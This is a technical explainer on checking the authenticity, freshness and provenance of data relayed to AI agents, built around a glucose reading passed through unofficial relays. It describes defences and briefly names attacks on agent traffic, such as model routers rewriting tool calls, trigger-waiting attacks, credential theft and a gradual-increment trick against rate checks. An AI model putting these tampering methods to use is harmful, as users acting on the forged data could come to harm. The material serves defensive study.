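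A valid signature of this kind proves that someone with the private key signed the covered parts. The user has to trust the signer and the way the verifier obtained the public key. One prominent use so far is to identify agents to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft from Cloudflare and Google engineers, describes how bots can sign their requests. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes a real signed request from an OpenAI agent. A site can use the agent's signature to recognise it, but that signature doesn't authenticate the data the site sends back.

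Signed responses exist mainly for scripts. In an example from WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, the browser checks a script's signature against an expected public key before running it. Chromium planned this feature for desktop version 141, according to its *Intent to Ship*, and West later confirmed that it had shipped. Dexcom could sign glucose readings in a similar way, and an agent could then verify any reading that a relay passed on unchanged. Companies that run language models could also sign the models' answers, but as of April 2026 Liu and colleagues found that none enforced cryptographic integrity between the model and the client.

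### Proofs of what a website sent

If the origin doesn't sign its data, a relay may still be able to prove what it downloaded. *DECO* (2019) introduced a way to do this without special hardware or any change to the website. TLSNotary, an open-source tool, uses a related method. For the glucose reading it would work as follows:

1. The tool server connects to Dexcom Share with the help of a second party, the notary. Each holds part of the secret needed for the encrypted session, so neither can complete it alone.
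2. The tool server logs in and downloads the reading. The notary takes part in the encryption but can't read the data.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the session, which fixes its content without revealing it.
4. The tool server shows the agent the reading and its time but keeps the user's password hidden.
5. The agent checks the revealed parts against the notary's signature.

This proves that Dexcom's server sent a reading of 200 in that session, but not that the sensor was accurate or that the phone had uploaded anything recently. The agent also has to trust the notary. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode* (2026) warns that a notary who colludes with the prover, here the tool server, could vouch for a session that never happened. The proof would therefore be worthless if the same developer ran both the tool server and the notary.

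The delay is acceptable for a reading that changes every five minutes. In benchmarks from August 2025, TLSNotary (2025) took about 5 seconds to prove a response of about 10 KB, or 10 seconds in a browser. Long conversations with a model are slower, because every request repeats the conversation so far. When Grigor and colleagues proved calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, the first call took 2.5 seconds instead of 1.8, and the 32nd took 6.6.

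TLSNotary's newer proxy mode is faster because the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the client and the website instead of sharing the encryption work. But an attacker who can redirect the verifier's connection to a fake server may be able to forge a proof.

The technology is still at an early stage. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that proves each of its decisions, using TLSNotary and a hardware-protected proxy. PSE, the Ethereum group that develops TLSNotary, plans the first production-ready release for the second half of 2026. Its roadmap lists support for TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, as paused. When there is an extra relay between the agent and the website, existing notary methods either let that relay read the data or can't handle requests assembled from several parts, according to *TrustedARI* (2026).

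### Routers in sealed hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a model router whose operator can't read or change the conversations passing through it. The part of the router that handles conversations runs in an enclave, a section of a computer isolated from the rest of the machine. The operator's other software manages accounts and billing but receives the conversations only in encrypted form.

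Before sending any data, a program on the user's computer requests an attestation from the enclave. The attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware platform, that includes a hash of the enclave's software, a random number the program just generated, and a hash of the current connection's certificate. The random number rules out an old attestation, and the certificate hash rules out one copied from another connection. If anything doesn't match, the program sends no data.

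The software hash identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. The researchers kept the enclave's core to 851 lines to make review practical. The core forwards each message unchanged to a provider on a fixed list. A user can read the source, build it and compare the hash. The researchers also planted ten faults to see whether coding agents could find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

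In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded against an ordinary router: rewritten tool calls, swapped software packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of credentials. AEGIS also forwards the model name in a request unchanged, so the operator can't quietly change it to a cheaper model's.

The protection adds little delay compared with a typical model call, which takes about a second. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code outside an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounts for about 2. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds, and a 4 MB request adds 183.

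Users still have to trust the hardware platform (Amazon's, in the prototype), the people or agents who reviewed the code, the authorities that issue web certificates, and the company that runs the model. The operator can see the size and timing of messages, and the paper cites work that reconstructed text from this kind of information. AEGIS is a research prototype. Companies such as RedPill and Phala already offer attested routers, but the paper criticises these for verifying the hardware only after the user has sent the data.

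A glucose tool server could run in an enclave too, which would prove which conversion code had produced 11.1 from 200, but not that the code was right. If the T1D Manager relay ran in an enclave, its attestation would be valid, but its output would still give the time without a date.

### Append-only logs

An enclave operator might show reviewers one version of the software and give some users another. An append-only log makes this harder. It is a public list that the operator can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without being detected. The log publishes a signed hash that summarises the whole list. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the list, and a consistency proof shows that a newer version of the list still contains everything in the older one.

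AEGIS's client accepts a software version only if both proofs are valid. In tests, it refused versions that weren't in the log and logs that had been rolled back. A dishonest log operator could still show two users different lists, so outside witnesses have to compare the summaries that different users receive.

Logs could help with tool servers, which developers often change without telling users. If developers had to log each version, an agent could at least detect that the glucose server was no longer the one its user had approved. A log of readings could also help people investigate incidents like the 2019 overdose.

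A log proves that someone recorded an entry and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the reading was correct. Publishing only a hash of each reading can still reveal the reading, because there are just 361 whole numbers from 40 to 400, and anyone who knew the sensor and the time could hash all of them and look for a match. To prevent this, the relay would have to add a long random number to each reading before hashing it.

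### Old readings with valid signatures

All of these methods can authenticate a reading that is too old to use. If the sensor signed a reading of 200 at 11 pm, the signature is still valid at 7 am. An attacker can resend the old record, which is called a replay attack. A cache or message broker can also resend it by accident.

The most useful protection is a signed measurement time. The agent subtracts it from the current time to get the reading's age, which will be wrong if either the sensor's clock or the agent's is wrong. If the sensor's clock is ten minutes fast, a 15-minute-old reading appears to be five minutes old.

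RFC 9421 has a field for when the signer created the signature, but that time doesn't show when the sensor took the reading. If Dexcom's cloud signed each response as it sent it, last night's reading could arrive with a signature made this morning.

A signer can also set an expiry time, after which the verifier should reject the message. The signed OpenAI request in Castle's example expires after one hour, which may be fine for identifying a bot but is far too long for a glucose reading. A ten-minute limit would be safer, but Share's usual delay can be longer than that, so the agent would have to reject many genuine readings. An expiry time also doesn't prevent someone from replaying a message several times before it expires.

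Sequence numbers can catch those repeats. Suppose the sensor numbers its readings and the agent has already received number 4127. If 4127 arrives again, it is a copy. If the next number is 4139, the agent has missed 11 readings and an hour has passed since 4127. This works only if the agent or its tool server stores the last number, and many agents start each conversation without it. If a relay withheld every new reading, 4127 would remain the latest, and only its measurement time would show that it was old.

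To test whether a response is new, the verifier can send a nonce, a random number that the signer must include in the signed response. A relay with an old response can't add the new nonce without invalidating the signature. Dexcom's cloud could answer such a challenge, but a sensor that only broadcasts couldn't. As with a recent signing time, the response might be new but contain an old reading.

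A replay can also go to the wrong person. Spammers sometimes obtain one validly signed email and resend it to many people, so DKIM2 signatures cover the addresses of the sender and recipient. The signature on a glucose reading should likewise cover the sensor's identity, and the agent needs a record of which sensor its user wears, or it would accept the brother's signed reading of 200 as the user's.

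### Range and unit checks

Share doesn't sign its readings, so the easiest checks to add today are on the number itself. The simplest is a range check, which rejects any value the sensor can't report.

For glucose, a range check also catches every mix-up between the two common units. Many sensors report values from 40 to 400 mg/dL, or 2.2 to 22.2 mmol/L after dividing by 18, and these numerical ranges do not overlap. If a relay labels 11.1 as mg/dL, the value is below 40, and if it labels 200 as mmol/L, the value is above 22.2. A value converted twice also fails the check, because 200 becomes 11.1 and then 0.6, which is too low in either unit.

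This works because the conversion factor is larger than the ratio between the ends of the range. Let the lowest value be L, the highest H and the factor k. A value v and its converted form v/k can both lie between L and H only if v is at least kL and at most H, which requires

k ≤ H / L

For the sensor, H / L is 400 / 40 = 10 and k is 18, so the condition can't hold. A fingerstick meter with a range of 20 to 600 mg/dL has a ratio of 30, so the check would miss some mix-ups. A reading of 25 could be a severe low of 25 mg/dL or a very high 25 mmol/L, which is 450 mg/dL. Outdoor temperature is ambiguous too, since 30 is ordinary weather in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

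When a value fails a check, the agent should tell the user that it received an unusable value, not silently fall back on the previous one. The rejected value may matter. Glucose sensors can show "Low" or "High" instead of a number when glucose is outside their range. If a relay replaced "Low" with a placeholder such as 39, a strict range check would discard an urgent reading.

Range checks miss wrong values that fall within the accepted range. The table assumes that the user's actual glucose is 120 mg/dL, the age limit for a reading is ten minutes, and the sensor's signature covers the value, unit and time.

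| What the agent receives | Range check | Age check | Sensor's signature | Fingerstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7, wrongly labelled mg/dL | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Last night's 200 with its original time | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Last night's 200 with a new time | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A forged 200 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
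| The brother's current 200 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the agent knows the right sensor | Catches it |
| 200 from a faulty sensor | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

### Rate of change and duplicates

A rate check divides the change between consecutive readings by the time between them. An apparent jump in glucose from 120 to 200 mg/dL in five minutes is a rise of 16 mg/dL per minute, eight times the example threshold given earlier for a rapid change. It is probably an error, a change of sensor or someone else's reading. The check needs the time because the same jump over 40 minutes would be quite possible.

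An attacker who knows about the rate check can get around it. By reporting each reading as 10 mg/dL higher than the last, they could make a steady 120 appear to rise to 200 in eight readings, or 40 minutes, without exceeding 2 mg/dL per minute. The check can also flag genuine readings, for instance just after the user recalibrates the sensor. Asking for confirmation of a flagged reading is safer than deleting it, especially if the apparent change is a sudden fall to 50.

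Duplicates are easy to find if each record has an identifier that every relay preserves. Without one, a program has to infer them from the values and times. The same reading might arrive from Share as 200 mg/dL at 8:00:00 and from a notification reader as 11.1 mmol/L at 8:00:40. A program that compared the raw numbers and times would treat them as two readings, and an agent might take the second as confirmation of the first. A looser rule, such as merging records less than a minute apart, would correctly treat them as one.

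The looser rule is riskier for insulin. Someone might inject 1 unit, decide it was too little and inject another unit 40 seconds later. If the program merged the two records, its estimate of active insulin would be 1 unit too low and its next suggested dose 1 unit too high.

Repeated values can also indicate a frozen app. Glucose can stay at 200 for two or three readings, but twelve readings of exactly 200 in a row are suspicious, even if each has a new timestamp. An agent that fetches only the latest reading can't detect this, so it should fetch at least the past hour of readings.

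### Comparison with another source

A second source can reveal errors that a single stream of readings can't, but only if it doesn't share the fault. A fingerstick uses neither the sensor nor the relays, but if its result differs from the relayed reading, the difference doesn't show whether the sensor or a relay is at fault.

Two accurate sources rarely agree exactly, partly because glucose changes between measurements. The agent should compare readings taken as close together in time as possible and allow for some measurement error.

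Comparing the resulting doses as well as the readings can help. If the fingerstick is 185 and the relayed reading is 200, the formula gives 1.7 units instead of 2, and many people would round both to the same dose. If the fingerstick is 120, the user should find out why the two readings disagree before injecting.

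## Standards for recording where data came from

If a fingerstick gives 120 mg/dL and the relayed reading is 200, the user knows something is wrong but not where it went wrong. A provenance record can help locate the fault because it lists where a piece of data came from, who handled it and what each handler did. Several standards define such records, but an unofficial relay doesn't have to use any of them.

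PROV, from the web standards body W3C, is a widely used general provenance model. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes its three building blocks. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file or a glucose reading. An activity happens over a period of time and uses entities or produces new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a running program, such as an AI agent.

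### The glucose reading as a PROV record

PROV treats a thing as a new entity when one of its fixed features changes. Moreau and Missier give the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, where "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be two entities. In the same way, the reading in Dexcom's cloud is a different entity from the reading on the phone, even if both are 200. In PROV's own notation, with illustrative times, the path described at the start looks like this:

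```
entity(ex:atSensor, [ex:reading="200 mg/dL"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:atSensor, ex:measure, 2026-12-05T08:00:00Z)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:measure, ex:sensor, -)

entity(ex:inApp, [ex:reading="200 mg/dL"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:inApp, ex:receive, 2026-12-05T08:00:04Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:inApp, ex:atSensor, ex:receive, -, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:receive, ex:dexcomApp, -)

entity(ex:inCloud, [ex:reading="200 mg/dL"])
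wasGeneratedBy(ex:inCloud, ex:store, 2026-12-05T08:00:20Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:inCloud, ex:inApp, ex:store, -, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:store, ex:dexcomCloud, -)

entity(ex:inClient, [ex:reading="200 mg/dL"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:inClient, ex:download, 2026-12-05T08:06:10Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:inClient, ex:inCloud, ex:download, -, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:download, ex:pydexcom, -)

entity(ex:inReply, [ex:reading="11.1 mmol/L"])
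wasGeneratedBy(ex:inReply, ex:convert, 2026-12-05T08:06:11Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:inReply, ex:inClient, ex:convert, -, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:convert, ex:toolServer, -)

used(ex:answer, ex:inReply, 2026-12-05T08:06:12Z)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:answer, ex:aiAgent, -)
```

Each of the first five groups gives a version of the reading, the activity that produced it, the time, and the program or device responsible. From the second group on, a "wasDerivedFrom" line links the new version to the one before it. The agent can work out that the reading was about six minutes old when it arrived and check the conversion by dividing 200 by 18.

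A dash marks something the writer left out. At the end of a "wasAssociatedWith" line, it stands for an optional plan, which could be the version of the conversion code. Dashes can also mark a gap in the path. If the developer of the tool server didn't know how the downloaded value came about, the server could write

```
wasGeneratedBy(ex:inClient, -, 2026-12-05T08:06:10Z)
```

which gives the time without naming an activity.

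The writer of a PROV record can also omit relays without indicating that any are missing, because PROV lets each application choose its own level of detail. The single line "wasDerivedFrom(ex:inReply, ex:atSensor)" is valid and true, but it leaves out the app, the cloud, pydexcom and the tool server. Readers therefore can't infer from a short record that the data passed through few relays.

It also matters who wrote the record. PROV can group statements into a named bundle and attribute it to someone. Ideally, Dexcom would write the first three groups above and the tool server would write the fifth. If the tool server wrote all of them, its account of what happened at the sensor would be second-hand. PROV has no built-in signature, so a program that needs proof of who wrote a bundle has to add one.

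PROV's generality also lets developers record the same data in different ways. The attribute "ex:reading" in the example is made up, and another developer might call it "glucose" and store the unit separately. The Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework describes PROV as more a framework that each field has to adapt than a single standard, which makes the records hard to use across fields.

### Provenance in health records

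HL7 publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, and based its Provenance record on PROV. The current release of FHIR is 5.0.0. HL7's *Resource Provenance* gives the draft for release 6, in which each record covers one activity, so the glucose reading would need a separate record for each hop.

A record must name the data it describes (the target) and at least one agent. Most other fields are optional, including the inputs, the time of the activity and a digital signature. Release 4 required the time when the record was made, but the draft doesn't. This change matters less because HL7 tells developers to use the fields in the health data itself where they exist, and a glucose observation can include its own time.

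The program that creates or changes the data writes the provenance record. HL7 gives instructions for software that converts data between formats, and these would suit the glucose tool server. The server would list itself as the "assembler" of the new value and could keep the original 200 mg/dL and link to it. Keeping the original is optional in FHIR, but *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction (mXDE)*, a profile for data extracted from clinical documents, requires a link to the source document.

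The system that receives a request often logs it separately in an entry called an AuditEvent. Because a different program writes this entry, the AuditEvent and the tool server's record can be used to check each other. If the tool server recorded a download at 8:06 but the receiving system logged no request at that time, one of the two records would be wrong.

A sender can attach a provenance record to new data in an HTTP header, but the receiving server may reject the request if the header is too long. It may also ignore the header and store the data, such as a glucose value, without its history.

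In England, the NHS uses a FHIR provenance record, *DM-Provenance*, to carry the digital signature on a prescription. A draft guide for the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform uses FHIR provenance to hold a practitioner's signature on a document. These records show who approved something, but not which systems a sensor reading passed through.

### What phone health stores record

Many glucose apps also save readings to a shared store on the phone, which is Apple Health on an iPhone and usually Health Connect on Android. Both stores automatically record which app saved each reading, and Apple Health also records the app's version. An app can add details of the device, such as its manufacturer and model. In Health Connect, it can also specify whether a person typed the value or a device recorded it, and whether a glucose value came from blood or from the fluid under the skin. The last detail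 is particularly useful because it can distinguish a fingerstick from a sensor reading.

The app's identity is the most reliable of these fields, because an ordinary app can't save data under another app's name. The device details are only as reliable as the app that supplied them. Suppose a relay copies a reading of 200 from a Dexcom notification and saves it to Health Connect. Health Connect will correctly list the relay as the source, but the relay may list the device as a Dexcom sensor or leave that field blank. Neither entry would show that the value came from a notification.

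If the official app saves the same reading, the store will contain two records from two apps. An agent that reads the source field might still mistake them for independent measurements, because the store doesn't record that one app copied from the other.

### Media files and datasets

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for media, now at version 2.4. It defines Content Credentials, which are signed records stored inside a file. They can list who made the file, with what tool, whether AI was involved, and later edits such as cropping. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the standard covers images, video, audio, PDFs and common Office documents. A PDF report of someone's glucose levels could therefore have Content Credentials.

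A program that checks a file can reach one of three results. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the file or its credentials, but the signer may be unknown to C2PA. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. The third result is that the file has no credentials. An organisation that issues signing certificates must meet the requirements in C2PA's certificate policy to join the trust list (C2PA, 2025).

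C2PA started a programme in June 2025 to test whether products follow the standard. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. These figures are a poor measure of how widely the standard is used, because products that haven't passed can also produce credentials, and a single popular camera or image generator could account for more files than all the others combined. C2PA designed the system to be opt-in, so many files will have no credentials for innocent reasons.

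Standards for datasets are less mature. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 affiliates of the Data & Trust Alliance, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0 of a data provenance standard, released in July 2024. OASIS, the standards body behind MQTT, then took over the work. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft of 7 May to public review until 12 June. The committee behind the draft is small. The draft needed five yes votes to go to review and received six, according to OASIS (2026).

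In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, the committee's co-chair, Bobbit, lists eight kinds of information: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, type of data, intended use, and restrictions. The PROV record above has no close equivalent to "intended use", which could help with glucose data. Dexcom's warning not to base treatment on its Clarity reports is information about intended use, and a relay can easily lose it.

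However, the baseline fields in Bobbit's talk, which include title, issuer and licence, describe a whole dataset. They could record the source and creation date of a set of glucose readings, but would not identify one stale reading among them. According to OASIS, Hugging Face model cards, which describe AI models on a popular hosting site, already include the Alliance's metadata. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), another standard on data provenance, was at the final draft stage in July.

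### Signed statements in a public log

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has taken a different approach with Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, or SCITT. It doesn't prescribe what a record contains. Instead, as Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe, it defines how to make signed statements public and permanent:

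1. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a test result or a list of components. The statement could also be a PROV record.
2. The issuer or someone acting for it sends the statement to a transparency service, which verifies the signature and applies its published rules.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt.
4. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt later, even offline.

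An issuer can correct a statement by registering a new one about the same product, but the old one stays in the log. Other parties can register conflicting statements, and the user has to decide which issuers to believe.

The architecture was written mainly for software, and it probably suits the tool server better than each reading. The developer could register a statement for every version, and an independent reviewer could register another confirming that the code divides by 18 and keeps the time zone. The agent would then refuse a version without a receipt.

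SCITT is too new for there to be much evidence of its use. Its architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. The IETF's page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* shows that its reference API was still in the publication queue in November. The page also lists 39 related drafts, 15 of which mention agents in their titles, which suggests considerable interest but doesn't show adoption. Several of the drafts concern records of an agent's own steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little reporting of protection against tampering for such records.

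| Standard | What it describes | Who writes the record | Signature | If a relay ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR Provenance | One step in the history of health data | The program that creates or changes the data | Optional | The value can travel without its history |
| Phone health stores | The app that saved a reading, and perhaps the device | The store, with details from the app | None on ordinary readings | The next program gets the value without its source |
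| C2PA | A media file or document | The tool that makes or edits the file | Required | A checker finds no credentials, or invalid ones |
| OASIS data provenance | A dataset | The data's issuer | Not among the baseline fields | The data arrives without its description |
| SCITT | Any statement about a product | The issuer | Required, plus a signed receipt | The user's program should reject a statement without a receipt |

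### Why records go missing

The developer of an unofficial relay has little reason to write a provenance record. Writing one takes extra work, few agents would read it, and it might draw the vendor's attention to an interface the developer has no permission to use. Even a willing developer would lack much of the information. The Share record doesn't show which sensor took the reading or when the phone received it, so a tool server could accurately write only the last part of the PROV record above.

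Other records are lost in transit. C2PA warns that taking a screenshot of a file, or re-exporting it with a tool that removes metadata, can strip its credentials. To recover them, C2PA suggests using a watermark, which is a hidden signal in the image or sound that can survive a screenshot, or a fingerprint, which is a value calculated from the content that a program can look up in a database. However, people can remove or fake watermarks, and fingerprints sometimes match the wrong file. Neither method would help with a glucose reading such as "200", because it contains no image or sound in which to hide a watermark and its fingerprint would match every other 200.

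Datasets can lose provenance information when they are copied. In a 2024 audit of AI training data, Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the licences they found with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for about 70% of the datasets. The researchers could recover many of the missing licences from the original sources, so the information often existed but had not been copied with the data. Licences are only one part of provenance, and the rate of loss may be higher or lower for sensor readings.

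### False records and private facts

A signed provenance record can still be false. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and that registration proves only that the issuer made them. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. A public log makes it harder for issuers to deny later that they made a false statement, which may deter a company with a reputation to protect but would probably deter an anonymous developer much less.

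Content Credentials also do not verify that a file's contents are true. If a relay produced a PDF with a false glucose value and signed it, a checker would correctly report the file as "valid". If the relay's signing certificate came from an issuer on the trust list, the result would be "trusted". If an agent repeated either result to the user without explaining what it meant, the user could be more likely to believe the false value.

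A true and complete record can also reveal a lot about a person. The PROV record above shows that someone wears a Dexcom sensor, lets an unofficial program log in to their account, and asked an AI agent about their glucose just after eight on a Saturday morning. FHIR also has fields for the patient, the place and the reason. If the agent puts all of this into the model's input, any model router between the agent and the model can read it too.

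HL7 recommends a separate provenance record for each patient when one activity involves several. A tool server that fetched readings for the user and their brother in one call would write two records, so that the user could share one without exposing the other. Under SCITT, an issuer can sign a hash of a sensitive statement and keep the statement private. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone could still learn something from the order of entries in a log. The timing of glucose readings might by itself show when a person wakes up or eats.

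An agent usually needs less than the full record. To avoid using the brother's reading, it has to know that today's sensor is the one the user registered, but it doesn't need the serial number. The tool server could replace the number with a random label that stays the same until the user changes sensors. But an investigator who later wanted to trace a faulty batch of sensors would need the server's help to recover the real number.

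### Partial records and how to read a gap

A partial record is generally better than none if it marks what is missing. Suppose the tool server reports only that it downloaded 200 mg/dL from Share at 8:06, that Share listed a measurement time of 8:00 UTC, and that the server converted the value to 11.1 mmol/L. The agent still has no certain information about the sensor or the phone, but it can check the unit and the apparent age of the reading, which is enough to catch two of the most common mistakes in a relay.

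A partial record can do harm when it looks complete. The field "source: Dexcom" may be true, but it omits every unofficial relay and could lead an agent to treat the value as official. A more accurate label would be "Dexcom Share, through pydexcom and a community server". If a developer has room for only one name, the last relay is usually safer, because a server can reliably record its own name.

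A missing provenance record is more suspicious when honest relays rarely omit one. C2PA advises caution with content whose credentials are missing or invalid. An invalid signature means that something changed, although the cause may be a harmless conversion, whereas a missing record may mean nothing. If only one in 50 honest glucose servers wrote records, the agent would learn almost nothing from a missing one. But if the user's own server had included a record with every reading for a year and then stopped, the agent should find out whether the server had changed before using the new readings.

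The agent shouldn't guess at information missing from a record, even if the omission was innocent. It can't assume that a glucose reading is recent without a measurement time, or be sure that the reading is the user's without a sensor label. The value may also have been converted even if the record doesn't mention a conversion. A fingerstick test can settle most of these doubts about the current glucose level.

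## How much weight a relayed report deserves, and how much models give it

An agent that receives a glucose reading through four relays still has to decide how much to believe it, even with a complete provenance record. Probability theory can give the answer in simple cases, but experiments from 2026 show that language models' answers often differ from it, for example because they treat copies of one report as separate evidence.

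### Errors along a chain

Suppose a sensor reports only whether glucose is above 180 mg/dL, and is always right. Each relay passes the report on but has a probability p of flipping it, independently of the others. Two flips cancel out, so the final report is wrong only if an odd number of relays flipped it. If the probability of error so far is e, one more relay changes it to

new error = e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p

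The first term covers a wrong report that the relay leaves alone, and the second a correct report that it flips. Starting from zero and repeating this step n times gives

error after n relays = (1 − (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

The agent also needs a prior, which is the probability that glucose is high before any report arrives. If this user is above 180 mg/dL 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

P(high, given a "high" report) = 0.1(1 − error) / [0.1(1 − error) + 0.9 × error]

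With p = 5%, the results are:

| Relays | Probability that the report is wrong | Probability that glucose is high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 68% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 51% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 19% |

After four relays, a report of whether glucose is high is still right 83% of the time, but a report of "high" is probably wrong. Glucose is usually below 180, so false reports of "high" outnumber true ones. A report of "not high" is much more reliable, with only a 2% chance that glucose is high.

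Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, derive an equivalent formula for word of mouth and calculate how many independent chains a listener needs to learn the truth. That number grows exponentially with chain length, rising by about 23% with each extra relay at a flip rate of 5%. The listener also has to know the flip rates. If "high" might turn into "not high" more often than the reverse, and the listener is even slightly unsure how much more often, no number of independent chains can make them certain. Glucose relays could easily have this imbalance, since a relay that smooths out short peaks would mostly lose "high" reports.

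A flip rate of 5% is far too high for software that copies a number. It is closer to the error rate of human retelling; Jackson and colleagues cite an online meme that changed in about 11% of reposts. Software errors also tend to repeat. For example, a program that mishandles a time zone does so every time. The formula shows how errors build up but doesn't predict how often pydexcom fails.

### What processing can and cannot add

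If a relay receives only the sensor's data, nothing it does can increase what that data reveals about the user's glucose. This result is called the data processing inequality. If X is the true glucose, Y is what the relay receives and Z is what it sends, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

A relay that filters noise can still make the data more usable. Suppose glucose is steady and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 16 mg/dL. Averaging four readings reduces that to 8 mg/dL, so an agent that receives the average has a more accurate estimate than one that receives just the latest reading. The relay adds no information, because an agent with all four readings could calculate the same average. If glucose were rising, the average would lag behind it.

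A relay can add information if it draws on another source, such as a fingerstick result for calibration, but a language model that only rewords a message adds nothing about the user's glucose. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of models as relays, cites earlier work in which accuracy collapsed within five stages of a delegated task.

### Counting one reading twice

If a Nightscout server and a kitchen display both got a "high" glucose report from the same four relays, the display's report adds no evidence to the server's, though an agent might take it as confirmation.

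The prior odds of high glucose are 1 to 9. After four relays, a "high" report is 4.8 times as likely when glucose is high as when it isn't (82.8% against 17.2%). Multiplying the prior odds by 4.8 gives odds of 0.54, or a probability of 35%. An agent that mistakenly treats the two feeds as independent multiplies by 4.8 twice and gets odds of 2.58, or 72%. Counting a third copy the same way would raise the probability to 93%.

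Two feeds can also share only part of their path. If each has four relays and they share the first one, two or three, the correct answer is 59%, 49% or 41%, respectively. A fault in the sensor would affect both feeds even if they shared no relays.

Engineers call this kind of reuse "data incest". An agent that knows the paths can correct for it by adding the evidence from both feeds, expressed as log-odds, and subtracting the evidence they share. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) gives an example in which one member of a network combines two estimates that both include a third member's estimate, then subtracts that estimate so that it counts only once. The correction can't be exact if the third member's estimate isn't available separately. An earlier paper, *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), reports that the correction performed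 very well in simulations. A glucose agent would therefore benefit from receiving the shared reading itself, with an identifier, as well as each feed's version.

### Finding shared ancestry

A good provenance record lists the relays that two feeds have in common. Without such a record, shared faults are better evidence of a common relay than shared correct values, since two independent sensors could both correctly report 200. If two feeds both have no readings between 3:10 and 3:40, or both show the same impossible spike, they probably share a relay. The user could also switch off one relay briefly and see whether both feeds stop.

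Programs can look for copied wording in text. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Their detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions reworded by three language models. Comparing the people, places and organisations named in each article separated nearly all the AI rewrites from independent reports of the same event. But this comparison recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a text-matching method that responded strongly to the wording of reports and barely to where they actually came from.

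If the agent still doesn't know where the feeds' data came from, it can calculate the probability both ways. In the example, the probability of high glucose is 35% if the feeds are copies and 72% if they are independent. The agent needs to find out which is true only if the difference would change its advice.

Formulas can also combine numerical estimates. Two independent glucose readings with standard errors of 15 and 20 mg/dL combine into an estimate with a standard error of 12. Covariance intersection, a method from 1997, can be used without knowing how the errors are related. For a single number such as glucose, it amounts to keeping the more precise reading, so the error stays at 15. This gives up some accuracy when the readings are independent but avoids overstating the precision when they are not.

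If the correlation between errors is known, the agent can be more exact. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard result for k equally precise sources with correlation ρ:

equivalent number of independent sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten feeds are worth only 1.8 independent ones.

### Subjective logic

A single probability can't distinguish a relay with a mixed record from one that the agent knows nothing about. Subjective logic distinguishes them with three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). A fourth number, the base rate (a), is the probability before any evidence. The overall probability is b + a × u.

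A common way to form such an opinion is to count past results. With r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

If seven of eight readings from a tool server roughly matched a fingerstick, the agent's trust in the server is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

Discounting weakens a report according to the agent's trust in whoever sent it. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which T marks the agent's trust in the sender and R marks the sender's report:

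b = b_T × b_R
d = b_T × d_R
u = d_T + u_T + b_T × u_R

Suppose the server's opinion that glucose is above 180 is 0.9 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty. After discounting, the agent's opinion is (0.63, 0.035, 0.335), and with a base rate of 10% the probability is 66%. The agent's distrust of the server adds to uncertainty, not to disbelief, because an unreliable server's report isn't evidence that the opposite is true. Discounting again for a second relay with the same record lowers the probability to 49%.

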